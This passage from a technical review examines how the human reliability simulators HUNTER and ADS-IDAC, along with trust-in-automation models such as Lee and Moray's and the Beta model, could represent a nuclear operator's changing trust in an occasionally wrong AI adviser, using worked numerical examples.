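Under this formula, half of the increase occurs within the first minute, so the lag delays it less than the 60-minute figure suggests.

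When tasks overlap or follow closely, HUNTER multiplies their stress values. In the example, the longer task starts 50 seconds before the shorter one ends. When the shorter task ends, the values are about 1.48 and 1.65, and their product is 2.44, which exceeds the analyst's rating of 2 for each task. Four consecutive three-minute tasks, each rated 2, would raise the product to roughly 6, above SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for extreme stress. An analyst who models ten checks of an adviser in half an hour would need to limit the product or rate each check as less stressful.

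The biology supports the idea that stress outlasts its cause, but it does not establish that an operator's error rate rises and falls in proportion to a hormone. The developers treat lag and linger as a replacement for dependence levels, since stress from one task now raises the HEP of the next. That leaves out the main source of dependence in Whaley and colleagues' SPAR-H guidance, a persistent misunderstanding of the plant. A virtual operator who stopped the pump because of a false water level would carry the stress into the next task, but not the false belief.

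### The developers' case for HUNTER

HUNTER's developers do not claim that it should replace worksheets everywhere. In the 2024 guide, they write that its main value lies outside the well-understood scenarios that existing methods handle. In *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2025) add that existing plants may have little reason to adopt a new method, because they would have to rework their risk models considerably.

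HUNTER's developers recommend it partly for what-if questions. An analyst can make the virtual operator tired or inexperienced, run thousands of variations and see where things go wrong. HUNTER's Procedure Performance Predictor does this with draft procedures to find steps where operators are likely to make errors. The developers see the runs as a way to choose which situations to test with real operators, and they still regard those tests as the gold standard.

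The 2024 guide includes a what-if study of a reactor startup, with 500 runs for each combination of conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the virtual operator completed the startup.

| Virtual operator | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal experience | 69.0% | 81.2% |
| Normal experience, also monitoring plant values | 77.8% | 89.2% |
| Low experience | 6.0% | 47.8% |
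| Low experience, also monitoring plant values | 5.8% | 51.0% |

Time pressure helped in every case, presumably by making the virtual operator fast enough for the eleventh step, where most failures occurred. At that step the operator has to latch the turbine, or make it ready to take steam, while the plant is in the right state, and a slow operator misses the opportunity. A real operator could go back and try again, but the virtual operator cannot. The developers say that the completion rates are probably lower than they would be in a real plant. The study is still useful for finding the step where timing matters, and the same reasoning would apply to a control room in which checking an adviser takes several minutes.

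HUNTER's time estimates are a second reason to use it. An operator can do everything correctly and still fail by finishing too late. Risk analysts normally compute the time available with a physical model of the plant, but they estimate the time required by interviewing instructors and operators. HUNTER builds up the time required from elementary tasks and gives a range instead of a single figure.

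These estimates can be no more accurate than the timing data. In one study, researchers timed 20 students and 20 licensed operators on Rancor and tried to fit 13 standard statistical distributions to the times for five kinds of elementary task in an emergency procedure. None of the 13 fitted the times for checking indicators, for either group. A modeller can still sample directly from the recorded times, but a normal distribution could misjudge how often a check takes unusually long, and those long checks matter most to an operator deciding whether there is time to verify a recommendation.

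The developers make their strongest claim about new technology, such as a new reactor or a digital control system with features no plant has used before, because it has little operating history from which to estimate error rates. In *Rancor-HUNTER*, Ulrich and colleagues give the example of thermal power dispatch, in which a plant diverts steam from making electricity to an industrial process such as hydrogen production. Operators would still open valves, read indicators and follow written steps, so HUNTER can combine known elementary tasks into a new procedure.

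This argument fits an AI adviser less well. Much of the operator's work would still be familiar checks and actions, but deciding whether to believe a recommendation is a different kind of task. GOMS-HRA has a category for decisions without a procedure, with its own time and error rate, which may be a reasonable starting point. However, its data do not distinguish an operator who has just seen the adviser make a mistake from one who has not.

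### What HUNTER can represent about advice

Boring and colleagues explain that they had switched off the decision-making part of the 2022 version, and that the model assumed operators follow procedures by rote. Later versions improved the PSFs, the timing and the links to other software, but the operator still follows a script. The 2024 guide describes a very simple model that compares one plant value with a threshold, and notes that real operators weigh several values, how fast those values are changing and the wider situation. In 2025, the developers described HUNTER as following a scripted path with flexible outcomes, without machine learning or a language model. It still used the SPAR-H PSFs, which do not include trust.

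In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulate a control room team with several language-model agents. They aim to capture problems such as suppressed dissent and errors that spread because someone senior made them. By contrast, HUNTER's virtual operator has no colleague who could object to the adviser's seventh recommendation, and no view of its own that could lead it to doubt the recommendation.

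An analyst could add an adviser to HUNTER today by writing it into the procedure, for example as a step that reads "carry out the adviser's recommendation". The virtual operator would then stop the backup pump whenever the adviser recommended it, apart from occasional slips. Rancor's procedure software would not count this as an error, even when the plant needs the pump, because it detects errors by comparing what the operator did with the goal of each step, and an operator who stops the pump as instructed has met the goal. To record an error of commission, the analyst would have to define the goal by the needs of the plant, such as keeping the pump running while the water level is low.

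A better approach within the existing program is to write two procedures, one in which the operator follows every recommendation immediately and one in which the operator spends three minutes checking each. Running both would show how much water the steam generators lose after the pump stops, how long the operator has to restart it, and whether the checking delays some other essential action. A worksheet doesn't provide any of these results directly. But the analyst would still need an estimate from outside the simulation of how often real operators follow each path, as with a worksheet.

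To make that number change during the event, someone would have to add a trust module. HUNTER's design allows for this, since its developers built the program so that users can replace parts or link new ones. The addition would affect all three modules:

- The environment module would need the adviser itself, which reads the plant's sensors and issues recommendations. It would also need to keep the reading of a failed sensor separate from the true water level, so that the adviser can be wrong while the plant model is right.
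- The individual module would hold the trust state, next to stress and fatigue, and apply an update rule to it after each experience with the adviser.
- The task module would offer a choice at each recommendation between acting and checking. The unused decision-making component would make the choice, with a probability that depends on the trust state.

HUNTER already has much of the rest. The elementary tasks give the time a check takes, the scheduler advances the plant while the operator checks, and the program could record the trust state at each step as it already records the PSFs. Trust belongs in the decision component because it affects which step the operator chooses. Entering it as another multiplier on the HEP would treat it as a PSF, which affects how well the operator performs a step already chosen.

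Lag and linger offer a partial model for the update rule, because they already let a condition persist from one task to the next. However, stress in HUNTER changes with time, building during a task and fading after it ends, whereas trust depends on what the operator learns. The wrong seventh recommendation should leave trust unchanged, or even raise it, until the operator finds out that it was wrong. The program would therefore have to track what the virtual operator knows as well as what is true, which HUNTER 2 did not do. Ulrich and colleagues came close to this idea in 2022, when they suggested that a future version could let the operator read a wrong value and act on it.

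Rancor could help supply the data for such a module. Its procedure software automatically logs each step, action and time, so researchers could record whether a participant looks at another instrument before following a recommendation. An earlier version of the simulator included a simple automated support system for operators, which researchers used to study how one human error leads to another.

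## IDAC and ADS-IDAC: simulating how a crew thinks

IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context) simulates an operator's beliefs about the plant, so its virtual operator can stop the backup pump because it wrongly believes that the water level is too high. In HUNTER, the virtual operator stops the pump only if a written step requires it. *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response* (Chang and Mosleh, 2007), a series of five papers, presents IDAC as a way to predict how a control room crew responds to an accident. ADS-IDAC is the program that runs the virtual crew with a simulated plant.

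### How a virtual operator reaches an action

Chang and Mosleh divide problem-solving into information pre-processing, diagnosis and decision-making, and action execution. During pre-processing, the operator notices only some of the available information and relates it to what they already know. During diagnosis and decision-making, the operator judges what is wrong, sets a goal such as restoring cooling, and chooses a strategy for reaching it. The operator then acts, the plant's response provides new information, and the cycle starts again.

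*A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009), a doctoral dissertation that Mosleh supervised, describes the memory this cycle relies on. Working memory holds the few items the operator is dealing with now, and intermediate memory holds what the operator noticed earlier in the event. A knowledge base holds procedures, engineering knowledge and past experience. An operator who needs the water level may recall an earlier reading instead of looking again, which saves time but can give an outdated value.

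IDAC has nine problem-solving strategies. Chang and Mosleh give each strategy example scores, from 0 to 10, for mental effort and for how responsible the operator feels for the outcome. Following another person's spoken instruction scores 2 for effort and 1 for responsibility. Asking for advice scores 6 and 4, and reasoning from the evidence scores 8 and 6. By these scores, an operator who treats the AI adviser's recommendation as an instruction would use less effort and feel less responsible than one who works out independently whether it is right.

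The crew can include a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant, though Coyne's version leaves out the consultant. The decision maker represents a senior reactor operator, who sets the goal and directs the written procedures. The action taker represents a reactor operator, who is the only one to touch the controls. The two have separate memories and knowledge bases, so they can hold different beliefs about the same plant. Even so, when the senior operator orders a pump stopped, the order joins a queue and the reactor operator carries it out.

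### Fifty influencing factors

Chang and Mosleh call a PSF a performance influencing factor. They list 50, compared with eight in SPAR-H, because a program needs every rule stated explicitly, while an analyst filling in a worksheet can use judgement to connect a few broad factors to behaviour. The 50 fall into 11 groups. Five groups make up the operator's mental state: perception and appraisal, strains and feelings, emotional arousal, cognitive modes and tendencies, and intrinsic characteristics such as self-confidence. The other six cover memorised information, physical factors, the team, the organisation, the environment, and "conditioning events", which are hidden faults such as a failed sensor.

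Within one time step, the groups affect each other in one direction only. New information changes how the operator perceives the situation, which creates strains such as a feeling of having too little time. Strains cause stress, and stress changes attention and bias. Bias then feeds back into perception by affecting what the operator notices in the next time step. Chang and Mosleh cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where about 100 alarms went off within minutes. In IDAC, that many alarms would increase the operator's information load and stress. Chang and Mosleh also cite research in which people under stress persisted longer with an unsuitable solution.

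Most factors have a score from 0 to 10. Analysts assess some directly, for example with a questionnaire about procedures, and the program computes the rest. It takes a weighted average of each group of main influences, raises each average to a power that reflects the group's importance, and multiplies the results. If one group scores zero, the product is zero. Minor influences then adjust the product:

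Adjustment = (1 − a) + 0.2 × a × W

W is the weighted average of the minor influences, and the parameter a, between 0 and 1, limits their effect. With a = 0.3, the adjustment ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, and it equals 1 when W is 5.

Chang and Mosleh work this out for time-constraint load, the feeling of having too little time. The main influence on it is how close the plant seems to danger. The minor influences are the number, rate and importance of alarms, the help available to the operator, and the operator's familiarity with the situation and self-confidence. The last three reduce the load, so the program first subtracts each from 10.

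Suppose the danger score is 6, each alarm score is 8, familiarity is 4, self-confidence is 5 and all six weights are equal. If the operator sees little help available (a score of 2), W is 7.17 and the load is 6 × 1.13, or 6.8. If the operator regards the AI adviser as excellent help (a score of 8), the load falls to 6.4. This change is small, and its effect is the opposite of the usual concern about overtrust. In Coyne's version, time pressure makes skipped steps more likely, so an operator who thinks highly of the adviser would feel less hurried and skip slightly fewer checks.

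These formulas are provisional. Chang and Mosleh state that the links between factors reflect their current knowledge and that they were still working on how to quantify the factors.

### The factors closest to trust

None of the 50 factors is trust, and none measures confidence in a source of information. Four come close.

| Factor | Chang and Mosleh's definition | Difference from trust in an adviser |
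|---|---|---|
| Confidence in performance | "the feeling of assurance whether the situation is on track" | Concerns the operator's own task |
| Self-confidence | "the operator's self-estimation of his/her overall problem-solving knowledge and skills" | Concerns the operator's own ability |
| Bias | "a cognitive preoccupation or obsession that causes strong confidence in reaching preset goals", despite contrary evidence | Concerns a goal or belief |
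| Perception of problem-solving resources | The operator's broad assessment of the help available, including colleagues, procedures and decision aids | Does not record how often one adviser has been right |

Confidence in performance most resembles a trust state because it changes during the event. It rises when the plant responds as the operator expects and falls when it does not. If the water level drops after the operator stops the pump, confidence in that task should fall. But the model does not connect this loss of confidence to the adviser who recommended stopping the pump.

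Self-confidence depends mainly on years of experience, so it stays constant during an event. Its effect on bias is unclear, since Chang and Mosleh warn that overconfidence can lead to bias and fixation but also suggest that low self-confidence can stop people from moving far enough from a wrong first estimate.

Bias can come from outside the operator, such as from a manager or a recognised authority. An adviser that plant managers strongly promote might count as such an authority, and an operator might then dismiss a gauge reading that contradicts its advice. A modeller could represent overtrust this way, but the bias would have to fall when the adviser proved wrong.

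Chang and Mosleh leave out learning during an accident because their scenarios last a few hours at most and they assume that learning takes longer. This is reasonable for engineering knowledge, but it excludes the change in trust that matters in the night-shift scene, between the operator's responses to the sixth and eighth recommendations.

### Coyne's simulated control room

ADS-IDAC connects the crew to RELAP5, a program that calculates temperatures, pressures and flows in a reactor. Coyne's plant model has more than 75 controls, 180 indicators and 70 alarms. Every 0.5 to 1 second of simulated time, a scheduler pauses the plant, updates the control panel, and lets each operator take in information, decide and act.

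The operators never receive plant values directly. Each value first has to pass a perception filter, which can block or distort it. One part of the filter is the scan queue, the list of readings that an operator checks regularly. Its maximum size depends on the operator's normal capacity N, the information load L, and how critical the plant's condition seems, C:

Queue size = N × (1 − g₁ × L) × (1 − g₂ × C)

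The constants g₁ and g₂, both below 0.1, set how sensitive the operator is. If N is 20, both constants are 0.05, L is 8 and C is 6, the operator can follow only about eight readings (20 × 0.6 × 0.7). When the queue is too long, the operator drops the readings with the lowest priority. Readings lose priority if they seem irrelevant to the current diagnosis. This makes good use of limited attention when the diagnosis is right, but an operator with a wrong diagnosis may stop looking at the gauge that would correct it.

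An analyst can also distort readings by adding a fixed error, scaling the value, freezing it, or setting an upper or lower limit on it. The program uses the same settings for a broken instrument and for an operator who misperceives a working one. "Bias" here is a setting the analyst enters, while in Chang and Mosleh's list it is a psychological state that depends on stress and experience.

Coyne bases the operators' decisions largely on recognition-primed decision-making, a theory of how experienced people under time pressure recognise a familiar situation and use a response that has worked before. The virtual operator uses fuzzy logic to compare the symptoms it has noticed with those of known events, so a symptom can partly match an event. It also holds "mental beliefs", conclusions such as "the level is too high" that can trigger memorised actions.

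Coyne's simulated operators have four strategies: waiting and monitoring, responding by instinct, following written procedures, and knowledge-based reasoning. They cannot ask for advice, which is one of IDAC's nine strategies. Coyne also uses only a small part of IDAC's factors. The ones that change during a run are time pressure, information load and the seriousness of the plant's condition, but not confidence in performance.

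The knowledge base links each control, indicator and alarm to the safety functions it supports, such as removing heat. A simulated operator who concludes that a function has failed can choose an action from a catalogue to restore it. The links also affect whether the operator follows procedures. For instance, an operator who has seen no sign of a leak into the containment building is more likely to skip a step that checks the pressure there.

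### One branch point, and why the tree grows

A discrete dynamic event tree is a set of possible histories of one accident that split at particular moments. Coyne gives the example of a backup feedwater pump that may fail when the reactor trips (shuts down automatically). When the trip alarm sounds, the program creates one history in which the pump works and another in which it fails. If the crew later tries to restart the failed pump, that history splits again into one in which the pump restarts and one in which it has failed permanently. The program follows one history at a time, saves the state of the plant and crew for the others, and returns to them later.

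Suppose the pump fails 2% of the time and restart attempts succeed 60% of the time. The three histories have probabilities of 0.98, 0.012 and 0.008. If the next procedure step can be slow, normal or fast, there are nine histories, and if the operator can also skip the step after that, there are 18. Diaconeasa and Mosleh (2018) explain in *Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification* that a complete history's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its branches. A permanent pump failure followed by a slow step (20%) and a skipped step (10%) has a probability of 0.008 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.00016.

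The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of branch points, a problem Coyne calls sequence explosion. If an operator can either accept or check each of the adviser's ten recommendations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories. If each response can also be slow, normal or fast, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. At one minute of computing per history, simulating them all would take about 115 years.

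ADS-IDAC can therefore end a history after a set time, when it reaches a specified condition, or when its probability falls below a cutoff. The cutoff can end too many histories when a run includes many decisions. If all six responses to each recommendation were equally likely, a cutoff of one in a million would end every history at the eighth recommendation, even though together they would cover every possible outcome. HUNTER's random draws avoid this problem.

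Coyne concludes that a fairly small number of branching rules can reproduce much of the variation between crews. A small set is useful only if the analyst chooses the right rules. A tree that doesn't branch on whether the operator accepts advice or checks it would miss the difference between a trusting operator and a wary one.

### Reasoning beyond the procedures

Later versions of the program add a reasoning module for knowledge-based behaviour, which is solving problems that written procedures do not cover. According to UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview*, the module simulates an operator who combines separate pieces of information into an overall picture of the plant and uses it to diagnose the accident. The simulated operator has limited attention, and their current ideas direct it. In the night-shift scene, such an operator could notice that the adviser's level reading does not fit the other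 instruments, but might also form a wrong idea and then overlook those instruments.

Diaconeasa and Mosleh test the updated program on an accident with misleading symptoms. A tube in a steam generator breaks, letting reactor water into the steam system, and a main steam line breaks at the same time. The steam line break hides many signs of the leak, and the radiation indicators that would normally reveal it fail. A crew can find the leak by reasoning or by following the procedure to a later step that uses the steam generator level.

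In the history they analyse, the crew finds the leak at that later step, and they calculate an 87.8% probability that it isolates the damaged steam generator, with a 5th percentile of 82.7%. They took the variance from estimates that various HRA methods had produced for an earlier study. The spread therefore reflects the variation in those estimates and does little to measure how sure anyone can be of the simulated crew's reasoning.

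### From a wrong belief to a wrong action

The best argument for ADS-IDAC is that it can show how a sensible operator comes to do something harmful. Coyne's main example is Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped, but emergency cooling started automatically and kept the core cool. The operators misread the symptoms as too much water entering the system and reduced the emergency flow, which led to severe core damage. Coyne notes that a rule such as "reduce the flow to prevent overfilling" is useful in normal operation.

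A virtual operator in ADS-IDAC could make the same mistake by applying an ordinary rule to a misleading reading, without any procedure requiring it. With a worksheet or a HUNTER script, the analyst has to think of the error first. This difference matters for an adviser that is occasionally wrong, because its recommendation may lead to a harmful action that nobody anticipated.

ADS-IDAC also defines human error by its effect on what the plant needs, so stopping the pump would count as an error even though the adviser recommended it.

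Coyne cites NRC reviews to argue that such errors matter in practice. One found nine cases from 1991 to 1995 in which operators bypassed safety systems, contrary to their training and procedures but without malicious intent. Another examined 48 risk-significant events from 1992 to 2000 and found that human error significantly affected the risk in 37 of them, each of which involved at least four human performance problems. These reviews make a good case for modelling linked errors, but showing that ADS-IDAC predicts them would require comparisons with real crews.

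The program also has a limited ability to surprise an analyst. Its operators combine beliefs, rules and actions that people have already put in the knowledge base, so they will not come up with a new reason to distrust the adviser. Adding more rules may not help, because Coyne reports that an earlier simulation with a very detailed rule set adapted poorly to new situations.

### How an AI's advice would pass through the filter

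Neither Chang and Mosleh nor Coyne simulates an AI adviser, so this account extends their rules to a case they did not test. In ADS-IDAC, operators and the control panel exchange information by posting messages to a shared board, each with a sender, a recipient, a type and content. A modeller could add the adviser as another sender. Its seventh recommendation would then be a message saying that the steam generator level is high, so the crew should stop the backup pump.

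The message type affects the outcome most. If the modeller treats the recommendation as an order, it joins the reactor operator's queue and the operator stops the pump without weighing the evidence, much as HUNTER's operator would. If the modeller treats it as a reading, it goes into memory, where it can support a belief that the level is too high but also compete with other readings. By choosing the message type, the modeller would settle, before the event begins, how readily the operator relies on the adviser.

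The operator may also miss the message. Coyne assumes that people are more likely to miss information they did not ask for, so an unrequested recommendation could go unnoticed during a flood of alarms. An operator who had asked the adviser for help would be more likely to notice the answer, whether or not it was correct.

An operator who accepts the false level can discover the error from the neighbouring gauges only if those gauges are in the scan queue. They would probably stay there because they relate to the same safety function as the adviser's reading, unless a heavy load had cut the queue to eight items and other readings had higher priority. Even an operator who reads the gauges might dismiss them through confirmation bias, the tendency to reject information that conflicts with an existing belief, which Chang and Mosleh include in their account of bias.

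Once the pump stops, the real level falls and new alarms appear. In the full IDAC model, this unexpected response would lower the operator's confidence in performance and increase the stress of uncertainty, prompting the operator to search for more information. The operator might then find the failed sensor and restart the pump. The eighth recommendation would still pass through the filter exactly as the seventh did, because no factor records that the adviser was wrong.

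A modeller could add a factor for confidence in the adviser, since Chang and Mosleh expect some applications to need extra factors. The operator's memory of recent results would affect this factor, which would influence whether the operator treated the next recommendation as an instruction or as a claim to check. But their scoring equation does not specify how much one wrong recommendation should lower confidence, or how many correct ones would restore it.

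## How trust models make trust rise and fall

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation have written update rules for how far trust moves after each good or bad experience, which IDAC does not specify.

Most trust research has not used models of how trust changes, because researchers usually measure trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and object that two people can give the same score while one's trust is rising and the other's is falling. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, likewise criticize researchers for mostly treating trust as a steady state.

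A single score can still be useful. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people worked through 40 trials with a decision aid. The aid's reliability and the participants' general inclination to trust machines both predicted trust after the last trial, and each extra percentage point of reliability went with about 1.3 more points of trust on a 100-point scale. An analyst could know both predictors before an event and score them on a worksheet, but that score predicts trust at the end. In the night-shift scene, the wrong recommendation arrives after six correct ones, when the operator's trust has probably just risen. A model has to follow trust through the event to represent that.

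*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) covers eleven models or families of models. According to the review, several depend on factors such as "faith" that nobody has defined well enough to measure. The three models below use inputs that a simulated plant and adviser could supply.

### Lee and Moray's time series

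In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could be set to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump responded wrongly. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply at each fault.

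Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the resulting equation as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input) and F records a fault. φ₁ is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ weight performance and faults, and A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. φ₂ and φ₃ control how much the previous trial's performance and fault still affect trust, and a(t) is random noise.

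If trust has settled at 8 and performance stays constant, a single fault lowers trust to 6 with the invented values φ₁ = 0.6, A₂ = −2 and φ₃ = 0. Trust then climbs to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 on the next three trials, because 60% of the remaining gap carries over each time. If φ₃ is 0.3 instead, the fault lowers trust by another 0.6 on the following trial, so trust reaches only 6.2. Either pattern fits the first of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that the effects of faults in that experiment spread over several trials.

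The equation uses only one previous trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, explain, on Moray's authority, that longer histories did not improve the fit. Older trials still affect trust through T(t−1). Raeth and Reising wanted a model for fighter pilots, so they added a term for danger, allowed faults of any size from 0 to 100%, and replaced the single previous trial with a weighted average of several. They felt that danger and different types of pilot required this longer memory, but they took the idea from the literature, not from new measurements. It is a reasonable guess about pilots, with less evidence behind it than the original equation has.

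Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not test why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that the equation may apply only to tasks with measured performance and recorded faults. In a control room, the fault term could record whether the adviser was wrong. An equivalent for performance is harder to find, but it could be measured by how close the steam generator level stayed to its target. The sum also has no limits, so a run of faults can push trust below the bottom of the scale.

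### Experience, cumulative trust and expectation

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, modelled trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. Their equations, with simpler symbols than the original, are:

T(n+1) = T(n) + k₁[E(n) − T(n)] + k₂[C(n) − T(n)] + k₃[B − T(n)]

C(n+1) = (1 − γ)C(n) + γT(n)

E is the latest experience with the machine. C is cumulative trust, a running average of the person's past trust, and γ sets how quickly older levels lose weight in that average. B is expectation bias, what the person expected of the machine, and it stays fixed during the interaction. Trust moves towards E, C and B at rates k₁, k₂ and k₃.

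In this example, an operator has trust of 0.80, cumulative trust of 0.70 and an expectation of 0.60. The rate k₁ is 0.2 and the other two rates are 0.1. A good experience counts as 1 and a bad one as 0.

After correct advice: 0.80 + 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.81

After wrong advice: 0.80 − 0.16 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.61

The wrong recommendation moves trust 19 times as far as the correct one, although the model uses a single rate, k₁, for both. The difference arises because a trust level of 0.80 is close to 1 and far from 0. If the operator's trust were 0.20, the experience term would add 0.16 after correct advice and subtract only 0.04 after wrong advice.

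If the adviser is always right, cumulative trust eventually catches up with current trust and drops out of the sum. Trust then settles at (k₁ + k₃B) ÷ (k₁ + k₃), which is 0.87 for this operator. If the operator had begun with an expectation of 0.20, trust would never exceed 0.73, however long the adviser's perfect record.

*Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents a model with the same three influences, fitted to data from two experiments. The first had 581 participants and was designed to raise and lower their trust several times. The second had 333 participants and distinguished misses, when the machine fails to report something present, from false alarms. National culture and gender both made a significant difference. US participants trusted less than Indian participants and reacted more strongly to misses.

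For a plant's adviser, a miss might mean giving no advice when a pump needs starting, so an analyst might need separate penalties for no advice and for bad advice. The national difference also suggests that parameters from one population may not apply to another. Licensed reactor operators may differ from both groups.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues consider the 2017 model hard to generalise because it depends on asking people whether they trust the machine. This is a serious obstacle to tracking a real operator's trust during a shift, but less of a problem in a simulation, where the program calculates the virtual operator's trust at every step.

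### Two counts: the Beta model

Guo and Yang represent trust with two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad.

Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

After a success, α rises by a weight wₛ, and after a failure, β rises by a different weight, w_f. In the model, trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose mean is the ratio above. The starting values of α and β represent the person's earlier good and bad experience with automation in general, according to *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024).

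Suppose that after five correct recommendations the night-shift operator has α = 16 and β = 4, so trust is 0.80. The weights are wₛ = 2 and w_f = 5, and all four numbers are invented. The next five steps are:

| Recommendation | Outcome | α | β | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | 16 + 2 = 18 | 4 | 18 ÷ 22 = 0.818 | +0.018 |
| 7 | Wrong | 18 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 18 ÷ 27 = 0.667 | −0.152 |
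| 8 | Right | 18 + 2 = 20 | 9 | 20 ÷ 29 = 0.690 | +0.023 |
| 9 | Right | 20 + 2 = 22 | 9 | 22 ÷ 31 = 0.710 | +0.020 |
| 10 | Right | 22 + 2 = 24 | 9 | 24 ÷ 33 = 0.727 | +0.018 |

The adviser would need 12 correct recommendations after the wrong one to bring trust back to 0.818.

The table assumes that the operator learns at once that the seventh recommendation was wrong. Guo and Yang make the same assumption and list it among their model's limits. If the operator believes the seventh was right and finds the failed sensor only after the ninth, trust first climbs to 0.857. Moving the seventh recommendation from the good total to the bad one then gives α = 22 and β = 9, or 0.710. The delay doesn't change the final figure, but for two recommendations the operator would have been far more trusting than the table shows.

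In this model, the order of successes and failures also does not affect the final level of trust. One failure in ten recommendations leaves trust at 0.727 whether it came first or last. In the other two models, a recent failure counts for more than an old one.

With D as the sum of α and β, a failure moves trust further than a success when:

α ÷ β > wₛ(D + w_f) ÷ w_f(D + wₛ)

For the operator above, the right-hand side is 0.45 before the sixth recommendation, which corresponds to trust of about 0.31. Above that level, a failure changes trust more than a success does. With equal weights, the threshold is trust of 0.5, so part of the asymmetry again comes from how high trust already is.

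Each new experience also matters less as the totals grow, and trust settles. For an adviser that is right a share r of the time, the long-run level is:

rwₛ ÷ (rwₛ + (1 − r)w_f)

If successes have a weight of 2 and failures a weight of 5, trust settles at 0.78 for an adviser that is right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. An operator who weighs failures more heavily than successes will undertrust the adviser permanently. Because trust settles as experience accumulates, one failure after hundreds of correct recommendations would hardly change it, even if a sensor had broken and the adviser had just become unreliable. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability stays constant.

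Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 participants from the 2017 experiment. Each participant steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with help from a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang treated each participant in turn as a newcomer, starting with typical parameter values from the other 38 people and adjusting them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

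The Beta model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Xu and Dudek designed OPTIMo to learn from both the machine's performance and the operator's interventions, but Guo and Yang left out the interventions so that all three models used performance alone. The comparison between the Beta model and Lee and Moray's is fair, but it understates what OPTIMo can do.

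The Beta model's error would presumably be larger in a simulation than this result suggests. The error rose to 0.085 when participants' ratings entered the calculation only every 25 trials. A simulation has no real person's ratings to correct the model, so it would have to rely on typical values throughout.

Typical values may also describe some people badly. Guo and Yang classified the participants as Bayesian decision makers, oscillators or disbelievers. Trust followed the model for the first type, swung widely for the second and stayed low for the third, whatever the detector did. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) and the 2024 study of personal characteristics also report three types. A simulation could pick a type at random at the start of each run. A single average operator would leave out disbelievers, who may well check everything,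 and oscillators, whose checking might be hard to predict.

### How much one wrong recommendation costs

In a 2021 experiment, Yang and colleagues measured trust on every trial. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. On each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, found out whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it would be wrong.

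| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The other two combinations were too rare to analyse. Failures changed trust more than successes did in both matched comparisons. When a participant's own choices were wrong throughout, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a correct one raised it by 1.6. When the choices were right throughout, the drop was 3.7 points and the rise 1.2.

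Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry but included only one or two failures, so participants might have been reacting to a rare surprise. Yang and colleagues found it with as many as 12 failures in 40 trials. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes in trust. However, they chose the number of participants assuming a large effect, so they could have missed a modest one.

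Trust depended on more than whether the aid was right. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell by 5.0 points when the participant's final answer was also wrong and by 3.7 when it was correct. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. Trust also fell slightly more after a wrong recommendation when the participant's own first choice had been correct, though that difference was just short of significance. After a correct recommendation, trust rose more when the participant's first choice had been wrong, but a correct final answer did not significantly increase the gain.

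In the night-shift scene, an operator who follows the seventh recommendation and watches the water level drop would therefore probably lose more trust than one who catches the error in time. The Beta model cannot represent this difference because it records only whether the adviser was wrong. Lee and Moray's model can represent some of it, because a fault that the operator corrects reduces the plant's performance less.

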